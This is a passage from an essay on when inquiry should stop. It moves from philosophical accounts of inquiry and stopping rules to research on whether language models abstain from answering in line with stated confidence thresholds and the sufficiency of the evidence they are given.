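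Friedman (2019) argues in *Inquiry and Belief* that one ought not to inquire into a question while believing a complete answer to it. Her example is the fictional detective Inspector Morse, who is called to a murder that he committed himself. He searches the scene, talks to witnesses and takes notes as he would in any other case, but he is only pretending to investigate, because he isn't trying to find out who did it. The same is true if he is innocent but believes he is guilty because an old enemy has planted false memories of the crime in his mind. It would be very odd for Morse to say, "I killed the doctor, but I wonder who killed the doctor." Friedman concludes that inquiry requires the attitude of having a question open, and that no set of actions is enough without it.

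Friedman accepts double-checking, but thinks that a fully rational person will suspend her belief before she does it. Friedman can also explain Hannah's case this way. If Hannah ought to check whether the bank will be open, and ought not to check this while believing that it will be, then she ought not to believe it yet.

A related worry is that someone who already knows the answer might feel entitled to ignore new evidence. Brown sets out the reasoning in *Knowledge, inquiry and dogmatism*. If the aim of inquiry is knowledge, a person who knows has achieved it, and more evidence might mislead her and make her lose that knowledge. But Friedman's rule still allows a believer to receive new evidence, and even to collect it to convince a stubborn friend, as long as she isn't trying to settle a question she has already settled.

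Weatherson (2024), in *Inquiry*, replies that it often makes sense to inquire into what one knows. In one example, Florian weighs his coffee beans on an excellent scale, which reads 24 grams, and then wonders whether the scale still works. He can't settle this by reasoning that the beans weigh 24 grams and the scale reads 24 grams, so the scale works. He needs another scale, even a less accurate one. Florian may already know that his scale works, but comparing it with a second scale could reveal a fault if there were one. Weatherson also describes an inspector who must randomly check a business that he inspected a few days earlier. The inspector knows that everything is fine, but random checks are a good policy and checking is his job. Weatherson thinks that people in such cases have good reasons not to use everything they know.

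Friedman could answer that this is what she means by putting a belief on hold. She and Weatherson would then disagree mainly about whether Florian still believes that his scale works while he tests it. Weatherson doesn't claim that his examples prove his point. On either view, the nurse can look up a dose that she is sure she remembers.

Falbo, in *Inquiry for the Mistaken and Confused*, proposes a more permissive rule, under which an inquiry is unacceptable if it is rational to be sure that it will bring no improvement. Becoming more confident, understanding the answer better and discovering a mistake all count as improvements. In her example, Gertrude wonders why the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave up smoking. He never did, so her question has no true answer, but she can find that out by looking into it. An inquiry can therefore also end properly when the inquirer rejects the question.

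But Falbo's rule would hardly ever make anyone stop. The nurse can rarely be certain that she would learn nothing from weighing the child again, so she could weigh the child fifty times without breaking the rule. She also needs some estimate of the benefits and drawbacks of continuing.

### Deciding whether to think

Unlike a check, thinking often brings in no new evidence, but it can still improve a decision. A nurse who repeats a multiplication may catch an error. In *Do the Right Thing* (1991), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the value of information to steps of calculation. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision minus the loss from the delay. One should stop thinking when no available step has a positive value, either because it would take too long for what it would gain or because no result could change the decision, as when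 a chess player has only one legal move.

This value is hard to calculate because one step can be useful only in combination with others. For example, the person who faces a penalty of 9 is 31% sure of her answer after it fails its check. If it passes another check, she is back at 80%, still below her threshold of 90%, so one more check alone is worth nothing. But if it passes two more, she reaches 97% and should answer. If checks are free, a plan to run two more and answer only if both are passed is worth 0.19 points, which she would miss if she looked just one step ahead.

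To get the exact value of a step, she would have to consider every sequence of results that could follow it and the best response to each. If each step has two possible results, 20 steps have over a million possible sequences of results. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) calls the optimal selection of computations "computationally intractable" and proposes a program that learns to approximate it. The program uses the fact that the value of information lies between what one step alone is worth and what perfect information would be worth, which are 0 and 0.31 in the example.

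An exact calculation would also defeat its own purpose, which was to avoid thinking that isn't worth the time. The calculation itself usually takes much more thinking than the step in question. Deciding whether to do the calculation would need another calculation, and so on. Weatherson quotes the economist Frank Knight, who wrote in 1921 that the rational thing is to be irrational "where deliberation and estimation cost more than they are worth".

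In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed a substitute that takes less work, which he called satisficing: decide what would be good enough, then take the first option that meets that level. For example, a woman selling her house might accept the first offer above £300,000. She only has to compare each offer with that figure, without estimating what the next ten buyers would pay, just as we only had to count the lead in the coin test once we had set the limit.

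This has drawbacks too. She may sell a day before someone would have offered £350,000, and if nobody will pay £300,000, she will never sell. Simon proposed adjusting the level, so that it falls when good options prove hard to find.

### When do people stop?

People seem to lower the confidence they require before answering as they spend longer on a problem, as Ackerman and Thompson reported. If they held to one target, their final confidence would be about the same whether an answer took five seconds or fifty. In many experiments, they are less confident in their slower answers. Ackerman (2013) explained this in *A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving* with a diminishing criterion model, in which a person's confidence in a solution rises as they work on it, but the confidence they require before answering falls.

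Ackerman tested the model by giving 44 undergraduates word puzzles. Each puzzle showed three words, such as pine, crab and sauce, and the students had to find a fourth that combines with all of them (apple). They rated their confidence three seconds after a puzzle appeared and every 15 seconds after that, then once more when they answered. Half of the students could press a "don't know" button, and 19 of those 22 used it at least once.

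She sorted each student's puzzles into quarters, from fastest to slowest. In the group with the button, early ratings for puzzles in the second quarter averaged 33 out of 100, and the students kept working. In the slowest quarter, their final confidence also averaged 33, but they gave the answer. This pattern persisted even though students could have pressed the button instead of giving an answer they doubted. They also didn't use the button mainly to get to the next puzzle quickly, since they pressed it after 57 seconds on average, later than they gave their answers.

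Confidence may also fall partly because people take a long struggle as a sign that a puzzle is hard. Ackerman accepts that this may contribute, but she thinks the falling criterion matters more.

Lowering the criterion over time isn't necessarily a mistake. A student who is 33% sure three seconds into a puzzle can expect to improve with more thought. If she is still 33% sure after a minute without progress, she has less reason to expect improvement, so stopping can be justified. The procedure as described also includes no penalty for wrong answers, so students had little to lose by giving an answer they thought had a one-in-three chance of being right. The experiment is good evidence that people accept lower confidence as time passes, but it can't show whether they lowered their criterion too far.

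Ackerman (2026), in *It's Time to Opt Out*, scored answers with points, so people's choices can be compared with the best policy. In one group, 50 people answered multiple-choice word analogies, rated their confidence and then chose whether to submit each answer. A right answer won two points, a wrong one lost two and "I don't know" scored nothing, so the best policy was to submit an answer whenever it was more likely right than wrong.

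On average, people were 81% confident in the answers they submitted and got 74% of them right. They were 39% confident in the answers they withheld, of which 34% were right. Confidence in submitted answers again fell the longer people thought, but confidence in withheld answers stayed about the same. Ackerman therefore added a third stopping rule to the falling criterion and a time limit. Under this rule, people give up when their confidence drops below a fixed level that doesn't depend on how long they have been thinking.

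People did much worse when the best policy was unusual. In another experiment, 63 people started with a bonus of 60 pence and lost four pence for each wrong answer they submitted, while right answers earned nothing extra. They could have kept the whole bonus by withholding every answer. They withheld 23% of their answers, about twice as many as a group with balanced rewards and penalties, but only one person took full advantage of the rule. Because nearly everyone fell far short of the best policy, tests of language models with such payoffs should compare them with people as well as with that policy.

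People also stop reasoning too soon when a wrong answer feels right. In one well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. When Ackerman gave students puzzles of this kind in an earlier study, they said "I don't know" only 7% of the time, although their success rate was about 35%.

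## What must a test show before it counts as evidence?

A simple habit can sometimes produce the same decisions as weighing the evidence, so a test is evidence of epistemic regulation only to the extent that simple habits would fail it. We can check this with made-up programs, because we know how each one works.

Suppose a hospital has ten files on patients with a rash, five from its allergy clinic and five from its emergency department. Each file has eight records, which a program reads one per turn, and the question is always which drug caused the rash. The prompt states a threshold and tells the program to abstain if its answer is less likely than that to be right. Five programs take the test:

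- The answerer names a drug in every case.
- The decliner abstains whenever the prompt mentions abstaining.
- The timer names a drug after four turns, whatever it has read.
- The sorter names a drug if the file comes from the allergy clinic and abstains if it comes from the emergency department.
- The regulator names a drug once the records make it likely enough to meet the threshold, and abstains if it finishes the file without getting there.

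Suppose also that all five programs would report the same confidence in their best answer if asked after reading a whole file, and that this confidence is accurate. For the clinic's files, it is 95%, 95%, 95%, 80% and 60%. For the emergency department's files, it is 80%, 60%, 40%, 40% and 40%. At a threshold of 75%, five files contain enough evidence, four from the clinic and one from the emergency department.

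### Do the decisions follow the threshold?

The regulator's coverage falls from 70% at a threshold of 50% to 50% at 75% and 30% at 90%. At every threshold, coverage is 100% for the answerer and the timer, 50% for the sorter and 0% for the decliner. Judged only by how often it abstains at 90%, the decliner would seem the most careful. Real models can behave much like the decliner. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, raised the average abstention rate of a group of models from 20% to 91% by adding a line that offered "I abstain" as a reply.

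Coverage can also fall in the right way by accident. A program could choose at random whether to answer each question, with a 70%, 50% or 30% chance of answering depending on the threshold. The monotonicity check catches this, because a program fails if it declines a question at a low threshold and answers the same question at a higher one. The random program would decline at the 50% threshold and answer at the 75% threshold in about 15% of cases.

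All five programs pass the monotonicity check, including the four that ignore the threshold, so passing is necessary but not sufficient. Moon adds that the check assumes the threshold doesn't change what the model believes. A model that reasoned more carefully under a strict threshold might sensibly answer a question it had declined under a loose one.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* compares a model's decisions with its stated confidence. It measures agreement as the share of decisions that match the rule "answer if your confidence is at least the threshold". At a 75% threshold, agreement is 100% for the regulator, 80% for the sorter, and 50% for each of the others.

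Agreement counts a near miss and a large mistake the same, so the paper also measures regret, the expected loss from decisions that break the rule. If the stated confidence is c and the threshold is τ, a decision that breaks the rule has a regret of (1 + λ) × |c − τ| points, and any other decision has a regret of zero. Dividing by 1 + λ gives normalized regret, which can be compared across penalties. At a threshold of 75%, λ is 3, and regret averages 0.54 points per case for the answerer, 0.28 for the decliner and 0.08 for the sorter. The answerer and the decliner break the rule equally often, but the answerer does so in three cases where it is only 40% confident.

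Agreement and regret are both calculated from the stated confidence, whether or not it is accurate. A program that claimed 99% confidence in every case and answered every case would have perfect agreement and no regret, though about three in ten of its answers would be wrong. So a test also has to check whether the stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. The paper acknowledges that a model's decisions may follow an internal probability that differs from the one it states.

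Moon uses a different kind of regret to test whether a model declines the right questions. If a model declines five questions, we compare how many right answers it gives up with how many it would give up by declining the five in which it has the least confidence. At 75%, the sorter gives up an expected 2.6 right answers, while declining the five lowest-confidence cases would give up 2.4. The difference is 0.2, or 0.04 per abstention. Since both policies abstain equally often, this difference can't come from one being more cautious overall.

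### Do the decisions follow the evidence?

Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: how often a program concludes when the evidence is sufficient, and how often it leaves the question open when the evidence is insufficient. At 75%, the regulator scores 100%, and the answerer, the decliner and the timer each score 50%. Ordinary accuracy can be misleading if most cases are alike. If nine of the ten files contained enough evidence, the answerer would make the right decision 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would still be 50%.

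The sorter scores 80% without reading any records. Calculating balanced accuracy separately for each department reveals the problem, because the sorter then scores 50% in both. This problem occurs in real data too. Bi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, tested models on investigations of accidents and vehicle defects. A rule that looked only at the source of a case reached a balanced accuracy of 83% overall, but exactly 50% within each source.

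The timer and the regulator can have the same average stopping turn even though only the regulator responds to the evidence. Suppose that in the five files with enough evidence, the decisive record arrives on turns 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The regulator stops on those turns, which average 4, and the timer always stops on turn 4. The timer stops on the right turn only once, and in two files it stops before the decisive record arrives. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, therefore compare each model with a rule that always stops at that model's average turn. One model that they had trained on ordinary examples seemed to stop because a conversation had become long, regardless of its content.

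The most direct test changes the evidence. We take the five files with enough evidence and remove the decisive record from each. We also make a control for each file by removing some other record. The regulator names a drug in all five controls and in none of the files without the decisive record. The other programs show no drop. The sorter, for example, names a drug in four files of each kind. Without the controls, we could not tell the regulator from a program that abstains whenever a file has fewer than eight records.

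| Test | Answerer | Decliner | Timer | Sorter | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains in most cases at 90% | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Passes the monotonicity check | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has lower coverage at higher thresholds | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Always agrees with its stated confidence | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Stops on the right turn on average | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
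| Has a balanced accuracy above 50% | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has a balanced accuracy above 50% in each department | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Concludes less often without the decisive record than in the controls | No | No | No | No | Yes |

In real files, it is often unclear which records are decisive. Bi and colleagues remove the items that a stronger model cited in its conclusion. But another model might justifiably reach the same conclusion from what remains.

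### Clues that the test leaves behind

Researchers often have to create cases with insufficient evidence, and how they do it can reveal which cases those are. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, use the question of when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. One passage names Bong Joon-ho as the director and another gives his year of birth. Deleting one passage makes the evidence insufficient but also shorter. Replacing it with a passage about the film's awards keeps the number of passages the same, but the new passage may share fewer words with the question. Another method keeps both passages and asks where the director was born, but the new question's wording can be a clue.

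These clues can be very strong. On one dataset, Chen and colleagues counted how many of a question's words appeared in the passage. This count separated answerable questions from unrelated ones with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was only 0.573 when people had written the unanswerable questions about the same passage. Fact-checking has a similar problem. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) recounts that on the FEVER dataset, systems given only the claim were competitive with systems also given the evidence.

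Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCheck*, tried to remove such clues by changing a single name. In the *Parasite* example, the second passage would then give someone else's birth year. The passages would no longer answer the question, but they would look almost the same. A classifier that used only surface features such as length and shared words scored 0.959 when the researchers deleted all the supporting passages, but 0.568 when they swapped a name.

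But a model could also detect the swap itself, because the new name doesn't quite fit the passage. On another dataset, a program scored 0.997 using only the probability a language model assigned to each passage, without connecting one passage to another. To separate the two effects, Han and colleagues also made versions with the new name in both passages. These versions are edited but still lead from the film to a director to a birth year. A model that follows the connection should rate them above the version with a single swap, while a model that only detects edits should rate both kinds below the original.

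A program that only checked whether a name in one passage matched the title of another got the highest possible score on an extended version of this comparison. Han and colleagues conclude that a good score shows that a model is sensitive to whether the names match, but doesn't establish that it reasons from one passage to the next.

Deleting evidence also tests only whether a model notices that something is missing. A model could pass such a test and still accept forged records. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, gave models math problems containing an unsupported premise, such as an invented price. The models flagged the premise 8 to 30 percentage points less often when they could use it in the calculation than when they couldn't. This may not always be a mistake, since a model can reasonably assume a premise in a question.

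Shortcuts also affect tests of whether a model knows its own limits. Some researchers train a probe to predict from a model's internal activity whether it is about to answer wrongly. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) points out that the probe may only be recognising the type of question. If a model is good at science and bad at history, a probe can do well by predicting an error on every history question. It can also learn that guesses on two-choice questions are right about half the time.

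They therefore estimate how well a probe could do using only information about the question, and subtract this from its actual performance. They take the remainder as an estimate of the model's awareness of its own knowledge. The subtraction treats the two sources of information as if they added up, which may not be true if they overlap. As another control, Moon checks whether a policy based on other models' accuracy chooses equally good questions to decline. If it does, the model may know which questions are hard in general without knowing which are hard for it.

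The nurse can reasonably use the type of case to decide how much evidence she needs, but she still has to look at the evidence to find out whether she has enough.

### Three ways to define "enough"

In the hospital example, we stipulated which files contained enough evidence. Researchers have to find this out some other way, and each way assumes a justification standard.

In their medical test, Liu, Qu and colleagues have a simulated doctor question a simulated patient, while a separate model attempts a diagnosis after every exchange. They count the evidence as sufficient at the first exchange where the diagnostic model's success rate rises by at least 50%, which they take to mean that a right diagnosis has become more likely than a wrong one. This method needs no human judgment about the evidence, but it measures only what is enough for that diagnostic model, and a better doctor might need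 fewer questions. "More likely right than wrong" is also a low standard for medicine, equivalent to setting λ to 1.

Their measure of optimal stopping also leaves out conversations without such a jump. If the success rate rises from 20% to 35%, 50%, 65% and 80%, the evidence builds up steadily and no single exchange counts as the right place to stop. Deciding when to stop may take the most judgment in these conversations.

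Accuracy can also rise for reasons unrelated to the evidence, as when a model gives an answer it learned in training that the passages don't contain. Chen and colleagues argue that whether passages answer a question depends on the question and the passages, not on what a particular model has already learned. That is right if the documents must support the answer, but if the answer only has to be correct, what the model learned in training is evidence too.

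Annotators can judge the evidence directly. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* by Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) labels each set of search results separately for clarity and sufficiency, and counts it as good evidence if it is both clear and sufficient. Human annotators agreed well, scoring 0.811 overall on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then labelled most of the data.

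People can agree on how to apply a standard even if the standard is wrong. Under its instructions, the language model calls a result sufficient if "the answer seems to be present", which is fairly loose. It also judges the result against the search query that produced it, so evidence could be sufficient for one step of a question but not for the whole. When trained agents answered with evidence labelled good, only 31.6% of their answers were correct. We can't tell from this figure whether the agents misused good evidence or the labels were too generous.

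*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) uses a different kind of annotation, in which people marked complete sets of evidence for each claim. A system has enough evidence if it receives one of these sets. This rule is clearer, but it could misjudge a system that finds good evidence the annotators didn't know about.

The third option is to use the finding of an official investigation. Bi and colleagues count a case as having enough evidence if the official report determined the cause. If a report establishes that an engine lost power but not why, the case should stay open. These labels are probably the closest of the three to the judgment we want to test, because they come from people who investigated real accidents and sometimes had to admit they didn't know the cause.

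But investigators may have seen wreckage or met witnesses that a written file describes only briefly. Agencies may also require different amounts of evidence. Four transport and chemical-safety boards determined the cause in 110 of 140 cases, while American investigations of vehicle defects did so in 7 of 130, though the defects may have been harder to explain. An agency may also close an investigation to work on more urgent ones, as Peirce would have advised, so an "undetermined" finding doesn't always mean that the evidence ran out.

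### What can a passed test support?

A good result might support the claim that a model's behaviour is right, that it is right for the right reason, or that it will carry over to new domains. These claims need different evidence. The sorter's behaviour is right in 80% of the hospital's cases, but for the wrong reason. At a hospital where only one of the clinic's five files and four of the emergency department's five had enough evidence, its balanced accuracy would drop to 20%.

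Balanced accuracy and regret help show whether a model's behaviour is right, and removing the decisive evidence helps show whether the reason for it is right. Only tests on unfamiliar kinds of cases can show whether the behaviour generalises. A model might respond to the right evidence in medical files and still fail on aviation reports, because it can recognise a decisive blood test but not a decisive crack in a propeller. But success in a new domain doesn't prove that the reason is right. If long files tend to be more complete in both hospitals and aviation, a program that only measures length will do well in both.

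A model could pass every test in the table without assessing any evidence. We only know that the regulator assesses evidence because we defined it that way. A program that stored the right decision for every version of every file would get the same results. Such a program becomes a less plausible explanation as researchers add new cases and new changes to the evidence, so the tests can make regulation the best explanation without proving it.

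Outputs also don't show which part of a system made the decision. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* notes that a fact-checking system can return "insufficient evidence" either because the model judging the claim abstains or because a validation rule overrides its verdict. Similarly, *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) notes that developers can improve calibration with temperature scaling, which rescales confidence scores after training without changing the model's parameters.

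A model's own account of how it decided isn't enough evidence. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models described themselves very consistently, but that their descriptions fitted other models about as well as they fitted the models that gave them. Christopher Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoids self-reports by adapting methods from research on animals, which can't describe their thoughts. These methods test whether a model can use its own confidence to make better choices. Success would show that its choices contain information about how likely it is to be right. To find out whether an internal estimate produces those choices, researchers would have to change the estimate inside the network and see whether the choices change.

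## Do models follow a standard of evidence that is stated to them?

When a prompt states a threshold, the first of the nurse's four tasks is already done, so the model only has to estimate, compare and act.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued that models make things up partly because training and tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A leaderboard that counts only right answers ranks o4-mini higher. If each wrong answer lost a point, o4-mini would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −5.

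Kalai and colleagues looked at ten tests from four well-known leaderboards and found only one that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. On that test, "I don't know" could still score lower than a reply with factual errors. They argue that adding another test that rewards abstention won't help much if all the others still reward guessing.

They propose stating the scoring rule in the question. In their wording, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and abstaining scores the threshold. At a threshold of 75%, someone who is 60% sure expects 0.60 from answering and gets 0.75 from abstaining. This rule is equivalent to a penalty of λ = 3, on a different scale.

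When the prompt told GPT-5-mini never to abstain and to make its best guess, the share of questions it declined dropped from 63.2% to 1.5%. It got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini under the same instruction. So its earlier abstentions weren't fixed behavior. But never abstaining amounts to a confidence threshold of zero, which is the easiest to follow because it requires no estimate of confidence. This result therefore doesn't show that GPT-5-mini could follow a threshold of 75%.

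In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with stated thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. Stating the rule also improved scores at the 50% threshold, where a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains. GPT-5's average rose from 0.05 to 0.18, Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.43 to 0.46.

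At thresholds of 75% and 90%, however, all four models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. One possible reason is overconfidence. Suppose a model is 95% sure of answers that are right only half the time. At a threshold of 90%, it will follow the rule by answering, and lose an average of four points per answer. Another possibility is that the threshold has some effect on the model's behavior, but the model doesn't compare it with its confidence.

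The models' own answers contained at least some of the information needed to decide better when to answer. Kalai and colleagues asked each model every question twice, had the same model judge whether the two answers agreed, and withheld the answer if they didn't. With the 50% rule stated, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

### A thousandfold increase in the penalty

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* tested ten models with penalties of 0.1 to 100 for a wrong answer, so the best confidence threshold for answering rather than abstaining ranged from 9% to 99%. The questions came from GSM8K (school maths problems), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields). The prompt listed the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, and required a numerical confidence. It didn't state the threshold, so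 the models had to work it out.

The penalty had almost no effect on how often the models abstained, and it didn't change their stated confidence. Their decisions mostly agreed with their stated confidence when the penalty was 5 or less, but agreement fell sharply at penalties of 10 and above.

The researchers then used a program to replace each model's decision with the one the optimal rule gives for its stated confidence. The table shows scores for three of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are divided by 1 + λ, so a model that gets everything wrong scores close to −1 and one that always abstains scores 0.

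| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that agree with it | Score from the model's decisions | Score when the program decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |

The program recovered a lot, but mainly by withholding answers. GPT-5-nano was 51% confident on average and the threshold was at least 91%, so the program withheld almost every answer and the score was near zero. None of the ten models scored above zero on this exam even with the program's help, so always abstaining would have been slightly better. The models' stated confidence was too inaccurate for the rule to pick out answers worth giving. Gemini 3 Flash's confidence, for example, differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average.

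On GPQA Diamond, where confidence was more accurate, the program did slightly better than never answering. It raised Gemini 3 Flash's score at high penalties from −0.063 to 0.007. GPT-5-nano had the largest mismatch between confidence and decisions on this benchmark. It was 68% confident on average, but only 0.5% of its decisions agreed with its confidence. On the school maths problems, the program slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's score. The model was nearly always right but only 81% confident, so the program withheld correct answers.

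The results suggest that, besides estimating their confidence badly, these models fail to compare it with the threshold or to act on the comparison. Even a badly overconfident model should abstain more when the threshold rises from 9% to 99%, unless it reports near-certainty about everything, which GPT-5-nano did not. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide, and to abstain if it was too low, made almost no difference.

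### Abstaining because the prompt mentions it

Moon tested the wording of Kalai and colleagues on smaller models to see whether the models would respond to the number or, like the decliner, only to the mention of abstention.

The main test used four openly available models with 3 to 8 billion weights, each saved at three stages of post-training, for a total of 12 checkpoints. Moon asked them short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA and gave the rule at several thresholds, with and without a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain".

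This line raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a stricter threshold should raise abstention. The table shows the percentage of questions that the models declined. The last three models were part of an additional, exploratory test.

| Model | No line, 50% | No line, 75% | No line, 90% | With line, 50% | With line, 75% | With line, 90% |
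|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 checkpoints | 24 | 20 | 19 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B (final) | 80 | 70 | 68 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B (final) | 8 | 4 | 3 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17 | 16 | 14 | 38 | 40 | 41 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 17 | 19 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66 | 67 | 66 | 79 | 80 | 80 |

A model that already abstains on 93% of questions can hardly abstain more. This can explain the results for the small models with the line, but not for Phi-4, whose abstention rate changed by only three points even though it could have risen much further.

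A second objection is that some of these models may have had little confidence in their answers. If OLMo 3 gave nearly all of its answers less than a 50% chance of being right, it should have declined them at every threshold. Moon accepts that most of the flat abstention with the line could be consistent with such low confidence. For OLMo 3, 483 of 500 decisions would fit, and its answers to those questions were right only 32% of the time. But low confidence can't explain the results without the line, where up to 40% of a checkpoint's questions failed the monotonicity check. Either the threshold changed the model's confidence, the decisions were partly noise, or the model wasn't applying the rule.

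Other changes in wording also affected the abstention rate more than the threshold did. With the threshold at 75%, the model abstained 35% of the time under one paraphrase of the rule and 10% under another. It abstained 9% of the time when asked to reply in a few words, and 55% when told it could answer "I don't know" but given no threshold.

Other studies report the same effect. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told three models to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Llama 3 8B then answered only 0.2% of the questions, so it avoided errors but was useless. Moon also cites Ling and colleagues, who found that adding an "Unknown" option to true-or-false questions inflated abstention, and Kim and Jung, who found that an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty.

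### When the probability is given

If models don't follow a threshold because they can't tell how likely they are to be right, then giving them that probability should help. Moon tested this on 50 questions. He showed the model its own answer, a probability that the answer was correct, and the threshold, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The model only had to compare two numbers, such as 70% and 90%.

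The 12 checkpoints barely used the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where ignoring it scores 0 and switching sharply at the right point scores 1. Switching gradually would score well below 1 even at the right point, but other measurements showed that the checkpoints also switched at the wrong point.

However, a model may discount the probability it is given. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave about as much weight to their own assessment of the answer as to the stated probability. A nurse might do the same if told that a dose she had just checked had only a 20% chance of being right. OLMo 3 relied mostly on the stated probability but still hardly responded to the threshold, so discounting doesn't explain its result.

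The checkpoints did better when Moon removed the question and answer and described only a quiz with an unspecified candidate answer. The average score rose to 0.182, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints scored between 0.30 and 0.51.

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, had found a similar gap in much larger models. They gave six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, multiple-choice questions with stated rewards and penalties. The models refused more often as the penalty grew, as Moon notes, but not nearly often enough. In the most extreme version, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never help, yet the models refused only 6% to 42% of the GPQA questions. They also refused some questions when wrong answers lost nothing, even though guessing could only help.

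Wu and colleagues then replaced the question with a gamble in which the model could pick one of four boxes or refuse to play. With the same extreme payoffs, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time, so they could work out that a bet was bad when they didn't also have a question to answer.

The researchers attribute this to models having trouble combining skills that they have separately. They tested this explanation by splitting the task into three calls to the model: answer the question, estimate the confidence, then decide whether to submit the answer. On GPQA questions with a penalty of 8, this raised GPT-4o's average score from −3.21 to −0.05. The average for all six models rose from −3.47 to −1.31, which is still worse than refusing every question. Listing the same three steps within a single prompt didn't help consistently.

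One printed reply shows how a model can make the wrong decision even after estimating its confidence well. The model gives its confidence as 95% and the penalty as 8, then refuses to answer because the possible loss is larger than the possible gain. It compares the sizes of the two payoffs but ignores their probabilities. The expected score for answering is 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55, so it should have answered.

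However, splitting the task lowered the average GPQA score from 0.341 to 0.304 when the penalty for a wrong answer was small (1 point lost, compared with 4 gained for a right one), because the models now refused questions that were worth a guess. A person also designed and ordered the three calls, so although the model supplied an estimate and made a comparison, the procedure required it to compare.

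### Payoffs and principles

Zong and colleagues got a more useful response from a single prompt, using a method called I-CALM. They ask the model for its confidence, state the payoffs, and add five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main test, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and abstaining earned 0.4.

If a right answer earns α, a wrong one loses β and abstaining earns γ, a model should answer when

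pα − (1 − p)β > γ, that is, when p > (β + γ)/(α + β).

With these payoffs the threshold is 1.4/2, or 70%. The prompt doesn't state this number.

On PopQA, GPT-5-mini answered 97% of the questions when simply asked for an answer, and 53% of those answers were wrong. With the I-CALM prompt, it answered 56% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Zong and colleagues then made the model guess on the questions it had declined. It had declined 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right, which is clearly better than abstaining at random.

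Still, if the model had applied the threshold to accurate probabilities, every answer it gave would have had at least a 70% chance of being correct, and only 64% were correct. A program that ranked GPT-5-mini's answers by stated confidence and kept the same number from the top did slightly better than the model's own choices, with 32% wrong instead of 36%. For the other two models, the I-CALM decisions did better than the ranking.

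These figures come from one set of payoffs, so they show that the prompt improves abstention but not that the model follows the payoffs. Zong and colleagues varied the payoffs separately and found that the reward for abstaining had the strongest effect. According to Moon, it had far more effect than the penalty for errors. This suggests that the models were not calculating the threshold. Raising the penalty from 1 to 3 moves the threshold from 70% to 85%, and so does raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 0.7, so a model that calculated it would treat the two changes alike.

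Kalai and colleagues' wording makes the threshold the reward for abstaining, but Moon also found that raising this reward had almost no effect. Moon suggests that whether abstaining earns anything matters much more than how much it earns. If so, models treat a reward as a sign that abstaining is welcome.

### Size, wording or task?

GPT-5-mini appears in three of these studies, so differences between its results can't be due to its size:

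| Questions | What the prompt says about abstaining | Share answered |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Nothing | 36.8% |
| SimpleQA | Never abstain | 98.5% |
| PopQA | Nothing | 97% |
| PopQA | Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29.0% |
| PopQA | I-CALM payoffs, confidence and principles | 56.4% |

Words about abstaining greatly changed the model's behaviour, but it is also one of the ten models whose behaviour hardly changed when the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100.

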